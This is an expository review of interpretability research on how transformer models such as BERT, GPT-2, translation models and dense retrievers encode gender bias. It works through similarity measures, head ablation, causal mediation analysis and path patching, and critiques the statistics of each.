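The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that put their weight on entirely different tokens. If a head in one model divides its attention over "She repairs hearts" as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the same head in the other model divides it as 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, the divergence is 0.15. Leteno and colleagues averaged these values over all the tokens, texts and heads in a layer.

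Hidden states need a different measure, because two models can store the same information in different dimensions. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis for such comparisons. The method has two steps:

1. For each model, find the directions along which the layer's hidden states vary most over a set of texts. Raghu and colleagues generally keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation, since the remaining directions are mostly noise.
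2. Find a direction in each model such that the two values rise and fall together as closely as possible from text to text, and record their correlation ρ. Then repeat this with directions uncorrelated with those already found.

The distance between the layers is one minus the average correlation over the c pairs:

distance = 1 − (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c

Suppose one model represents women as +1 and men as −1 in dimension 5, and the other represents women as −3 and men as +3 in dimension 200. The method can flip the sign of one representation and rescale it to match the other. Their correlation is then 1, so this pair would add nothing to the distance.

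Both measures rose towards the top of the network. Attention differed most in the second-to-last layer and hidden states in the last. Fine-tuning usually affects BERT this way, and Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues also found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that it mainly changes the top layers. In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (2020), whose protocol Leteno and colleagues adapted, Hao, Dong and colleagues saw a similar rise between models that differed only in their random seed.

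Balanced models differed from imbalanced ones slightly more than models of the same kind differed from each other, but this gap was not significant and was about the same in every layer. Leteno and colleagues also compared different layers and examined the classification token's attention to "he" and "she", but neither analysis gave a clear result.

### Why the layers might look alike

Both models started from the same pretrained BERT, so they share any gender associations that BERT learned in pretraining and kept through fine-tuning. Comparing them can therefore detect only what the imbalance in the fine-tuning data added. Leteno and colleagues limit their claim to this added effect when they report the experiment, but their general conclusion is about gender bias as a whole.

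Averaging can also hide a local change. If the divergence of one head rose from 0.1 to 0.6 while the other eleven in its layer stayed at 0.1, the layer's average would rise only to 0.14. The problem is worse for hidden states. If 500 directions remain after the first step and the only one that encodes gender loses its counterpart completely, the distance rises by 1/500, or 0.002.

SVCCA is also largely insensitive to how strongly a layer expresses a direction. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that measures based on canonical correlation give a distance of zero between representations that differ only in the strength of their directions. If imbalanced data tripled the strength of the gender direction, the classifier could rely on it much more while the SVCCA distance barely changed. The distance would change only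 if the rescaling altered which directions SVCCA keeps in its first step, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) explains.

The negative result is still informative, because measures of this kind can detect changes that affect behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested a related, weighted measure on 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The distances between models had a rank correlation of 0.57 with differences in their accuracy on sentences outside the training distribution. A thorough reorganisation of one layer would therefore probably have been visible, but a small change confined to gender might not have been.

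A newer similarity measure would not necessarily resolve the question. According to *Erased, but Not Gone*, centered kernel alignment has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks that started from different random values. But when Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least, centered kernel alignment showed a detectable difference only after they had deleted 97% of them. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a benchmark of more than 20 similarity measures, none of which was consistently the best.

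Some of the unfairness may also lie in the final classification layer, which the comparison left out. Orgad and colleagues trained this layer on gender-balanced biographies and kept the rest of a pretrained RoBERTa model fixed. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.15, compared with 0.76 after ordinary fine-tuning. Two models with the same fixed layers have identical hidden states, so SVCCA could not reveal any difference in fairness between them.

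Hao and colleagues also tested a layer's influence more directly. They reset one layer of a fine-tuned model to its pretrained weights and measured how far the final hidden states moved. Resetting a lower layer made little difference. Similarly, swapping a layer between a balanced and an imbalanced model and measuring the equalized-odds gap could show whether any single layer contributes to the unfairness.

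### Twelve runs for 144 heads

In their second experiment, Leteno and colleagues set one head's attention weights to zero "through all the layers" of the fine-tuned model, tested the model on new biographies, and then did the same with the next head. They call this zero ablation "noising".

They ran this test twelve times. BERT base has 144 heads, so each run must have removed the head with the same number from all twelve layers, first head 1, then head 2, and so on. Because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, each run amounts to removing one randomly chosen head per layer. The twelve runs are therefore more like repeats of a random control than tests of twelve particular components.

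For each run they recorded accuracy and the equalized-odds gap in each occupation. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of predicted surgeons who really are surgeons with the share of surgeons whom the model finds. They then summarised the twelve gaps for each occupation in one number, which they call the amplitude:

spread = largest gap in the twelve runs − smallest gap in the twelve runs

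An occupation's spread is its largest gap minus its smallest, so if the gap for surgeons ranged from 0.12 to 0.31, the spread would be 0.19. Leteno and colleagues compared the spread with each occupation's size and gender ratio, which is the share of the less common gender divided by that of the more common one. The ratio is 0.81 for professors and 0.19 for paralegals. In the imbalanced model, the spread was largest for rare occupations with lopsided ratios. In the balanced model, it grew as occupations became rarer. The researchers inferred that all heads encode bias uniformly, except in rare and lopsided occupations, where some heads are fair and others very unfair.

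A small spread could mean that all the heads contribute about equally or that none of them contributes. Suppose the gap in the undisturbed model is 0.30. The spread is zero if every run lowers the gap to 0.20, and it is also zero if no run changes the gap. The measure can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the undisturbed gap.

The design also can't rule out that one head in one layer is important. If head 3 of layer 5 widens the gap by 0.10 and head 3 of layer 9 narrows it by 0.08, removing both lowers the gap by only 0.02, assuming their effects are additive. The remaining heads in a layer may also make up for the missing one. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that BERT heads in the same layer often attend to similar tokens. If one run did stand out, any of the twelve heads removed in it could be responsible.

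A few influential heads could make the effect look uniform. If ten of the 144 heads mattered and lay at random positions, about seven of the twelve runs would remove at least one of them. Most runs would then have some effect, even though more than 90% of the heads had none. Vig and colleagues tested GPT-2's heads individually and found that a small share of them accounted for most of the effect.

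### How much spread comes from chance

The spread is also less reliable in the occupations where it was largest. In an occupation with ten women in the test data, one changed prediction moves the women's rate by 0.1. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes such jumps in many common classification metrics and warns that they can exaggerate or hide differences between groups.

To see how much spread could arise by chance, suppose that all head numbers are equally unimportant. Removing any of them gives each person a 5% chance of switching from a correct prediction to a wrong one or the reverse. The largest and smallest of twelve draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart, so as long as the gap keeps its sign:

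expected spread ≈ 3.26 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/women + 1/men))

Applied to the estimated numbers of professors and paralegals in the test data, and to an invented occupation with ten women, this gives:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Effect of one changed prediction in the smaller group | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors, imbalanced data | 8,460 | 10,390 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Paralegals, balanced data | 45 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
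| Paralegals, imbalanced data | 76 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Invented occupation | 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The spread follows the pattern that Leteno and colleagues found. It is tiny in a common occupation, larger in a rare one and largest in a rare one with few people of one gender, even though no head number differs from any other. Their result is therefore weak evidence that heads differ more in such occupations, but it does not show that the heads are alike. When they fine-tuned the model again, different heads stood out. Chance would produce this change, but retraining could also move a real effect to other heads.

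Other occupations besides paralegal also have few biographies. In the published version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, six of the 28 occupations each account for less than half a percent of the biographies. They warned that test sets must be large enough to represent every gender in every occupation, and they reserved 25% of the full dataset for testing. Leteno and colleagues started with only slightly more than half as many biographies, then discarded some to make their two sets.

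The gender gaps in these data vary between models even when no head is switched off. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes an experiment on the same biographies with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The researchers fine-tuned it on 50 random samples at each of four sizes. With 10,000 training biographies, the models labelled only 41 people in the test data as surgeons, 30 of them correctly. Most of these models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the reverse.

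The researchers required more than ten predictions for each gender when they compared occupations, so even with 120,000 training biographies they left out paralegals, DJs and rappers. They had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations to compare how much the gaps varied across all four sizes. Leteno and colleagues drew their conclusion about unfair heads from occupations of this kind.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show how noise inflates summaries of this kind. They studied differences in accuracy between social groups. Summaries such as the highest value minus the lowest are too large on average, because noise pushes some values up and others down. For the variance, the size of the error is exact:

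average observed variance = true variance + average variance due to noise

Subtracting an estimate of the noise corrects the result. In a dataset on incomes, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were after such a correction. The same reasoning applies to differences between heads, but the correction would need adapting. Leteno and colleagues presumably tested the same people in every run, so the noise comes mainly from borderline predictions that change when anything is removed.

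Leteno and colleagues advise against removing the heads that give the most unfair results, because this could seriously harm the model's performance. They found no relation between the F-score and the gap across their runs, so the gap does not predict how much a removal would reduce accuracy. Removing the head number with the smallest gap would also mean choosing the most favourable of twelve noisy results, and the improvement might disappear on new biographies. A stronger test would remove each of the 144 heads separately, record the probability of the correct occupation, and then measure the gap on biographies not used to choose the heads.

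## Do a few heads carry the gender effect in GPT-2?

In 2020, Vig and colleagues tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately. They found that ten heads, most of them in the middle layers, have as much effect as all 144 together on how GPT-2 responds to a pronoun's gender. In 2023, Chintam and colleagues searched the same model with other sentences and found most of the relevant heads in its late layers. The two results are compatible because the experiments gave GPT-2 different tasks and swapped different values.

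### How mediation analysis divides an effect

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of changing the text passes through a given component. When "man" replaces "nurse" in "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" rises from 3.1% to 31.5% and that of "she" falls from 22.4% to 2.4%. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the change in the ratio of "he" to "she" divided by the original ratio, which is about 92.6 here. They divide by the original ratio because the ratios vary widely between sentences. Even with "man" as the subject, "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she" across their 17 templates.

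To study attention heads, they used the sentences adapted from WinoBias and Winogender. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they changed "she" to "he". The score y is the probability of the continuation "was screaming", which refers to the farmer, divided by that of "was caring", which refers to the nurse. In y(she, he), the text contains "she" but the head under test uses its attention weights from the "he" version. The total effect is y(he, he) / y(she, she) − 1, the direct effect is y(he, she) / y(she, she) − 1, and the indirect effect is y(she, he) / y(she, she) − 1.

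Suppose y(she, she) is 0.50, y(she, he) is 0.55, y(he, she) is 0.60 and y(he, he) is 0.65. The total effect is 0.30, of which 0.10 passes through the head and 0.20 takes other routes. The parts add up here because swapping the head's weights raises the score by 0.05 whichever pronoun is in the text. Nothing guarantees this in a network as non-linear as GPT-2, so Vig and colleagues checked it by comparing the two increases for every head and every WinoBias sentence:

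y(he, he) − y(he, she) ≈ y(she, he) − y(she, she)

A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation, so a head generally contributes about the same amount with either pronoun, though the results are fairly scattered.

The indirect effect in this experiment measures only the effect of where attention from the pronoun goes, and leaves out whatever the word "he" itself contributes. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "nurse" and "farmer", which come before the pronoun, have the same hidden states in both versions of the sentence. A head with swapped attention weights therefore combines the same information from them in different proportions.

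### Heads in the middle layers

This format fitted 160 prompts from the WinoBias development set and 44 from Winogender. For their main results, Vig and colleagues dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. This left 87 WinoBias and 21 Winogender sentences for GPT-2 small. Those counts imply that the first step removed about 44 WinoBias sentences and 16 Winogender sentences. In those sentences, changing the pronoun had pushed GPT-2 against the stereotype.

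The filter more than doubled the average total effect on WinoBias, from 0.115 to 0.249, and raised it on Winogender from 0.020 to 0.103. An untrained copy of the model had effects of 0.07 and 0.05, presumably because a filter that keeps only positive cases produces a positive average even from noise. The effect of training is therefore clear on WinoBias and less so on Winogender. The main results cover only sentences where GPT-2 follows the stereotype, but the researchers found that largely the same heads ranked highest on the unfiltered sets.

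They swapped the attention weights of each head separately, then those of all the heads in a layer together. In both tests, the largest effects were in the middle of the network. The shorter conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), lists the ten heads with the largest indirect effects on WinoBias. Counting layers and heads from 0, four of them are in layer 5 (heads 5, 8, 9 and 10), three in layer 7 (heads 1, 5 and 8), two in layer 4 (heads 3 and 6) and one in layer 6 (head 0). The strongest is head 8 of layer 5 (5-8). The untrained copy showed no such concentration in the middle layers.

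The top three heads attend to different words. In the nurse example, head 5-10 attends to the person who fits the stereotype (the nurse after "she", the farmer after "he"). Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that person, and head 4-6 attends to the other person. All three have positive indirect effects, so you can't tell which reading a head supports just from the word it attends to.

Vig had noticed head 5-10 a year earlier by looking at attention patterns. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), GPT-2 small continues "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if "She" referred to the nurse, and the version with "He" as if "He" referred to the doctor. In this head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Such a pattern only suggests a cause, but the swaps showed that the head's attention does affect the continuation.

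The results were less clear for BERT. It fills in masked words, so it has no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. Vig and colleagues tried six scoring rules, and the total effect in BERT large ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the rule. A few heads stood out under one rule but not under another.

### Ten heads out of 144

Testing heads one at a time does not show how many are needed to produce the full effect. Testing every group is infeasible, since there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads from 144. Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. Top-k selection, which takes the k heads with the largest individual effects, requires 144 tests. A greedy search, which adds the most useful remaining head at each step, requires 1,395 tests to choose ten.

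Top-k and greedy selection can pick different heads when the heads' effects overlap. Suppose head A has an effect of 0.10, head B has an effect of 0.09 but only repeats what A does, and head C has a separate effect of 0.05. If we select two heads, top-k picks A and B, with a joint effect of 0.10, while the greedy method picks A and C, with a joint effect of 0.15.

On WinoBias, swapping the first ten heads that the greedy method chose matched the effect of swapping all 144. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. The next four came from layers 7, 1, 0 and 0, although no head from layers 0 or 1 is among the ten with the largest individual effects. On Winogender, swapping about 4% of the heads (roughly six) was enough to match the full effect.

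Vig and colleagues call the gender effect sparse on this basis, but the effect of all 144 heads is a net figure. Many heads have a negative indirect effect, which means that giving such a head its "he" weights makes the stereotypical reading of "she" more likely. Suppose ten heads add 0.02 each, 67 add 0.002 each, and the remaining 67 subtract 0.002 each. The ten heads have a total effect of 0.20, the same as all 144 together, because the effects of the other 134 cancel out. If signs are ignored, though, the effects of those 134 heads add up to 0.27, which is more than the ten contribute.

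Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, provide figures that help to judge how close GPT-2 is to this case. They repeated the attention experiment on the unfiltered sentences with a slightly different score, and compared top-k and greedy selection with the best of 1,000 random sets:

| Method in GPT-2 small | WinoBias, 10% of heads | WinoBias, 40% of heads | Winogender, 10% of heads | Winogender, 40% of heads |
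|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Top-k | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Greedy | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

In every model tested, about half the heads raised the score and half lowered it. But on WinoBias, going from 14 greedily chosen heads to 57 increased the effect by only 8%, so the effect there is concentrated, and the many weaker heads that push in the same direction add little. On Winogender the increase was 25%, which suggests a less concentrated effect, though Winogender had only 44 sentences.

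At the smaller size, the best of 1,000 random sets had a surprisingly large 72% of the greedy method's effect on WinoBias. This does not refute sparsity, because the best set probably contained some of the strongest heads. Any two particular heads would appear together in about nine of 1,000 random sets of 14. The average random set would have been a more useful control.

The number of heads needed is more certain than which heads they are. Yan and colleagues also trained a mask to select heads. Only 44% of the heads chosen by either this mask or top-k were chosen by both, but the two methods' effects on WinoBias differed by less than 5% at every size, so different sets of heads can evidently work almost equally well. The greedy method selects heads and measures their effect on the same sentences, so some of its advantage may come from fitting those sentences, particularly the 21 in the filtered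 Winogender set.

The claim that the gender effect is sparse has two more limits. First, the ten heads match the effect of attention, but part of the total effect bypasses attention. For example, "he" may make "was caring" less likely whoever else is in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, this direct effect was substantial, though smaller than the joint indirect effect of all the heads. Second, how concentrated the effect is depends on how it is scored. When Vig and colleagues used three other measures of the change in probabilities, the same heads stood out, but the remaining heads had more visible effects.

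### Do the heads work independently?

If heads act independently, the sum of their separate effects equals their joint effect. Vig and colleagues compared the two for all the heads in each GPT-2 model and found that they differed by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. They concluded that the heads act mainly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias.

Close agreement between the totals is good evidence against widespread duplication, but interactions in opposite directions could cancel out. Yan and colleagues looked for them by swapping pairs of heads from layers 6, 8 and 9 on WinoBias and computing:

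interaction = joint effect − effect of first head − effect of second head

Some pairs of heads had a larger joint effect than the sum of their individual effects, and others had a smaller one. So the heads interact, but their interactions largely cancel out in the total.

The experiment also gives the heads little opportunity to interact. The words before the pronoun keep their hidden states, and when every head takes its attention weights from the altered sentence, an early head cannot change a later head's weights. The heads can still affect one another through the feed-forward networks, which process the sum of the heads' outputs. Heads that are nearly independent here could still interact when their outputs are zeroed.

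### Three searches through the Professions sentences

Chintam and colleagues looked for the heads that carry gender information to the end of sentences such as "The nurse said that", where GPT-2 predicts the next word. They used the Professions templates with 299 occupations, which gave 5,083 sentences. In the altered versions, they replaced occupations stereotyped as female with "man" and those stereotyped as male with "woman". They swapped the heads' outputs at the last word and compared three ways of choosing heads.

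The first was mediation analysis with top-k selection. They stopped at ten heads because the effects quickly became small after that.

The second method was automated circuit discovery, which treats the model as a graph where each connection carries one component's output to another. It goes through the connections one by one, replacing the value each carries with the value from the altered sentence. If the replacement changes the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities by less than 0.01, the method deletes the connection. The heads still connected at the end form part of the circuit.

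The third was a mask with one adjustable number m for each head. It mixes the head's ordinary output with the one from the altered sentence:

output = (1 − m) × ordinary output + m × altered output

Training adjusts all 144 numbers together to minimise a sum of three terms:

P(stereotypical pronoun) / P(other pronoun) + λ × (expected number of selected heads − 10) + KL(ordinary predictions ‖ masked predictions)

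The first term rewards the mask for reversing GPT-2's choice of pronoun. The second pushes it towards selecting at most ten heads, with a weight λ that training also adjusts. The third penalises changes to the model's predictions overall, so the mask should avoid heads that affect much besides the pronoun.

Five of the top ten heads were the same in all three searches. Three random sets of ten would share 0.05 heads on average, so chance can't explain this overlap. Mediation analysis and circuit discovery agreed with each other more than with the mask, which picked four heads that neither of the others did. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the penalty in the mask's third term may be the reason, since the other methods have no such penalty. The agreement is evidence that the result does not depend on the search method, but not that the heads would matter in other sentences, because all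 three searches used the same templates, replacement words and position.

### Why one study found middle layers and the other late ones

Most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues found were in the last four layers. They attribute the contrast with the earlier study mainly to the choice of dataset, but the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Vig and colleagues | Chintam and colleagues |
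|---|---|---|
| Example | "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" | "The nurse said that" |
| Change to the text | "she" to "he", at the end | "nurse" to "man", near the start |
| Value swapped | A head's attention weights | A head's output |
| Position of the swap | The pronoun | The last word, "that" |
| Predictions compared | "was screaming" and "was caring" | "he" and "she" |
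| Location of most top heads | Layers 4 to 7 | Layers 8 to 11 |

The tasks alone could account for much of the difference. In the longer sentence, both continuations begin with "was", so the probability of that word cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of "screaming" and "caring". GPT-2 predicts this second word from the hidden state of "was", one token after the pronoun. A head's output at the pronoun can affect the prediction only if a head in a higher layer moves that information to "was". There is no higher layer after the last one, so a last-layer head's output at the pronoun has no effect on this score. The test is therefore biased towards earlier layers for any pair of continuations that begin with the same word.

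GPT-2 predicts the pronoun after "The nurse said that" from the same position where the researchers made the swap, so heads in the last layer can contribute to the prediction directly. Chintam and colleagues propose that lower layers first enrich the hidden state of the occupation word and that later heads then copy gender from it to the end of the sentence, which would explain why the information arrives late. This fits the neuron experiments of Vig and colleagues, who intervened at the occupation word itself and found the largest effects in the earliest layers.

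The choice of value to swap also matters, because swapping attention weights misses any head that attends equally strongly to "nurse" and "man". Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping outputs on WinoBias and attention weights on the Professions sentences, but neither study ran both experiments.

More recent work on GPT-2 small supports the view that pronoun prediction depends on late layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked components without altered sentences, because earlier research had shown that the choice of alteration can change which components a search finds. They computed gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and looked for directions the gradients shared. Across twelve tasks, including one on gender bias, components specialised for one task or a family of related tasks were in layers 7 to 11. Layers 0 to 2 contained heads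 that served most tasks, and the heads in layers 3 to 6 had neither role.

The same study casts doubt on whether the heads behind the gender effect are specific to gender. To test a set of components, the researchers kept only the directions associated with it and measured how far the score of the expected word rose above that of its competitor. Nine general heads from the first three layers produced a rise of 4.51 on the gender-bias task, the largest on any of the twelve tasks. Two components that the method had classed as specific to subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are", produced a rise of 2.20 on the gender-bias task. They produced rises of only 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks, though scores on different tasks may not be on the same scale. Gender and agreement both require GPT-2 to keep track of the subject of a sentence, which may be why they share components.

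### Training only the selected heads

Chintam and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning the heads they had found was a good way to reduce bias. They trained GPT-2 small on 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, changing only the selected heads. For comparison, they separately trained ten random heads that none of the three searches had found, the attention parts of the last four layers, and the whole model.

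They measured bias as the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, where 0.50 means no preference. Besides WinoBias and the Professions sentences, they used the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Part of the model trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
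|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 27.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ten heads from the mask | 27.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 26.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

On CrowS-Pairs the selected heads did better than the random ones, which brought no improvement. On WinoBias the random heads did slightly better than the selected ones, and training the last four layers or the whole model worked best. The selected heads' modest advantage on Professions is the least surprising result, since the searches used Professions sentences. Heads from circuit discovery gave the same results as those from mediation analysis on every measure, even though the reported overlaps imply that the two sets differed, so their results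 don't add independent support.

Training ten heads damaged GPT-2's general ability to predict text, measured by perplexity, much less than training the whole model did. Random heads caused the same damage as selected ones, so the benefit came from training fewer parameters rather than from the choice of heads. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.77 with both the random heads and those chosen by mediation analysis.

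The random control also has a weakness, because most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas the random heads could come from any layer. The advantage on CrowS-Pairs might therefore come from training any few late heads. The significance tests do not rule this out, since they compare each trained model with the original GPT-2 and not with the random control.

Even a clear success would be indirect evidence about where the gender effect arises. Chintam and colleagues cite research on factual knowledge in which the locations identified by causal tracing did not predict where edits to the model would work. Fine-tuning can also train a head to counteract a bias that comes from elsewhere in the network.

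## Do later studies of translation, search and image models find gender heads too?

Three studies from 2026 found small sets of attention heads that affect how gender is handled in models that translate text, rank search results and classify photographs. These heads do more than produce bias. Removing them makes translation models refer to women as men. In the search models, the heads probably also help to represent a document's topic. Removing the heads from the image model helps it recognise more female doctors but makes it worse at recognising nurses.

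### Translating "she"

The English word "librarian" has no gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "il bibliotecario" or "la bibliotecaria". In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", only the pronoun shows which is right. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested translation models on 1,582 pairs of such sentences that differ only in the pronoun. They counted a pair as correct only if the model translated both versions with the right gender, so a model that always uses the feminine form gets no credit.

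In Italian, TowerInstruct translated 33.3% of the pairs correctly, GemmaX2 43.2% and TowerPlus 64.3%. The general-purpose models they are based on, Llama 2 and Gemma 2, scored 12.9% and 10.2%.

To find heads that might be responsible, the researchers ranked all the heads by how much attention they give the pronoun while the model writes the article and noun for the profession. The same group had already reported two such heads in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026). When TowerInstruct translated the words for the person that "she" refers to, heads 10 and 25 of layer 15 gave "she" average attention weights of 0.19 and 0.16, compared with at most 0.04 when it translated the words for the other person in the sentence.

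This selective attention is suggestive, but a result in the same paper is a good reason not to rely on it. TowerBase, an intermediate version of the model, had extra training on translation data but none in following instructions. Its two heads attended to "she" much more than Llama 2's did (0.17 and 0.16, up from 0.11 and 0.12), yet it got a slightly smaller share of pairs right (12.3%, compared with 13.1%).

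In the later study, the researchers therefore removed the heads. They zeroed the output of the top head, then of the top two together, and so on up to 20. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "il" and "la". They used only pairs that the model had originally translated correctly. These are the results for Italian, at the point where removing more heads began to make little difference:

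| Model | Heads zeroed | Share of all heads | Feminine forms that became masculine | Masculine forms that became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 | 0.4% | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 | 1.8% | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 | 1.0% | 27.2% | 0.6% |

French and Spanish gave similar results. In TowerInstruct, the masculine article became more probable on average than the feminine one in "she" sentences after four heads were disturbed in Italian, five in French and six in Spanish. In GemmaX2, the probability of the feminine article fell somewhat with the first head and more with the seventh, or with the twelfth in Spanish. In TowerPlus, it fell gradually. TowerPlus was the best of the three at following the pronoun but depended least on these heads, perhaps because it has other routes for the same information. The models can be compared only loosely because each was tested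 on the pairs it could translate, 358 for TowerInstruct and 673 for TowerPlus.

Zeroing up to 20 randomly chosen heads left the probabilities largely unchanged. But the random heads could come from any layer, while the most prominent heads in TowerInstruct are in layers 15 and 16, so this comparison may not show whether zeroing other heads in those layers would have the same effect. The stability of the masculine forms doesn't settle this, because a model that had lost its ability to use any context might also default to masculine forms.

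### A masculine default

Manna and colleagues conclude that the models use masculine forms by default unless evidence from the context overrides that choice. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with "they", TowerPlus still chose a masculine form for 89.1% of the professions in Italian and 92.8% in Spanish. It had both the strongest masculine default and the most correct pairs of the three translation models. Training evidently enabled it to override the default without weakening that default.

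A small invented model shows how a default produces the asymmetry. Suppose a head outputs h = 1 for "she" and h = 0 for "he", and the rest of the model computes:

log-odds of the feminine article = 4h − 2

When the input is "she", zeroing the head lowers the probability of the feminine article from 0.88 to 0.12. When it is "he", zeroing the head changes nothing because its output was already zero.

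A head that responds to both pronouns could give almost the same result. Suppose h is +1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and the log-odds of the feminine article are 5h − 3. Zeroing the head lowers the probability of the feminine article after "she" from 0.88 to 0.05. The probability of the masculine article after "he" falls only from 0.9997 to 0.95, although the head shifted the log-odds equally for both pronouns. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a masculine default, but weaker evidence that the heads carry only feminine information. Measuring the log-odds would help to distinguish heads that carry only feminine information from heads that respond to both pronouns.

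Other kinds of model also seem to default to the masculine. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that a pre-transformer language model had masculine gender built into its weights, and that the gender information in individual words mattered mainly for feminine phrases. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate speech. Translating "I am curious" into Italian requires a masculine or feminine adjective, and the speaker's voice may influence the choice. They hid the 5% of the audio that mattered most for this choice. Among the translations that still contained either form of the word, more than 70% of the feminine forms became masculine. The change from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%, however much audio they hid. The two rates were closer in models with another architecture. Conti and colleagues regard the masculine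 default as a conjecture.

*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports that translations tended to be masculine where a probe could barely recover the speaker's gender from the hidden states.

The heads therefore support a legitimate use of gender in translation, and removing them can also make a model rely more on stereotypes. In GemmaX2's Italian translations, ablation changed 69.8% of the feminine forms that went against the stereotype for the profession, but only 31.3% of those that agreed with it. The difference was smaller in TowerInstruct (78.5% versus 69.3%) and absent in TowerPlus.

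### Search heads that carry more than gender

In dense retrieval, a search engine turns the query and each document into separate vectors, then ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, examined five such models, one based on BERT and four on smaller relatives of it. Their 118 queries, such as "career opportunities nurse", do not call for results about either gender. Each document came in three versions, for instance recommending nursing to "women", "men" or "you". Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions usually scored lower than the neutral one, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one.

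The researchers first swapped hidden states between versions, one token and one layer at a time. Swapping the gendered word's vector before the first layer already changed the score, so they conclude that the gender signal originates in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the versions differ only in the gendered words, and swapping a word's embedding amounts to swapping the word.

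Some of the models use the final hidden state of the first token to represent the whole document. In the one the paper examines most closely, the effect moved from the gendered word to the first token in the later layers. In a model that averages the hidden states of all tokens, the effect stayed at the gendered word, whose hidden state is already part of the average.

To find the heads involved, Chen and colleagues used path patching, which measures how much one component affects the output through another:

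1. Run the lower-scoring version of the document with one head's output taken from the higher-scoring version, and save the value that a chosen later component then takes.
2. Run the lower-scoring version again, replacing only that later component with the saved value, and measure the score.

They scaled the result by the original difference between the two versions:

effect = (score after patching − original score) / √(1 + difference²)

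If the versions' scores differ by 1 and the patch closes the whole difference, the effect is 0.71. If they differ by 0.1, closing the whole difference gives an effect of only 0.10, so pairs with nearly equal scores have little influence on the average.

The strongest effects came from the last layer. In the models based on DistilBERT, whose six layers the paper numbers from 0, the main heads were 3 and 11 of layer 5. Heads 1, 5 and 10 of layer 4 had weaker effects. The same heads appeared whether the researchers compared male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral versions. In the BERT model, the main heads were also 3 and 11 of the last layer, possibly because DistilBERT's layers began as copies of some of BERT's. In MiniLM, another small model, the effect was spread over more heads.

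Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced the score differences in all three comparisons, most of all between male and female versions. But it did not reduce the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions. In those cases the neutral word was often in the query too, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", which gave the neutral document an advantage unrelated to gender. After the researchers excluded such documents, replacing the outputs had a more uniform effect.

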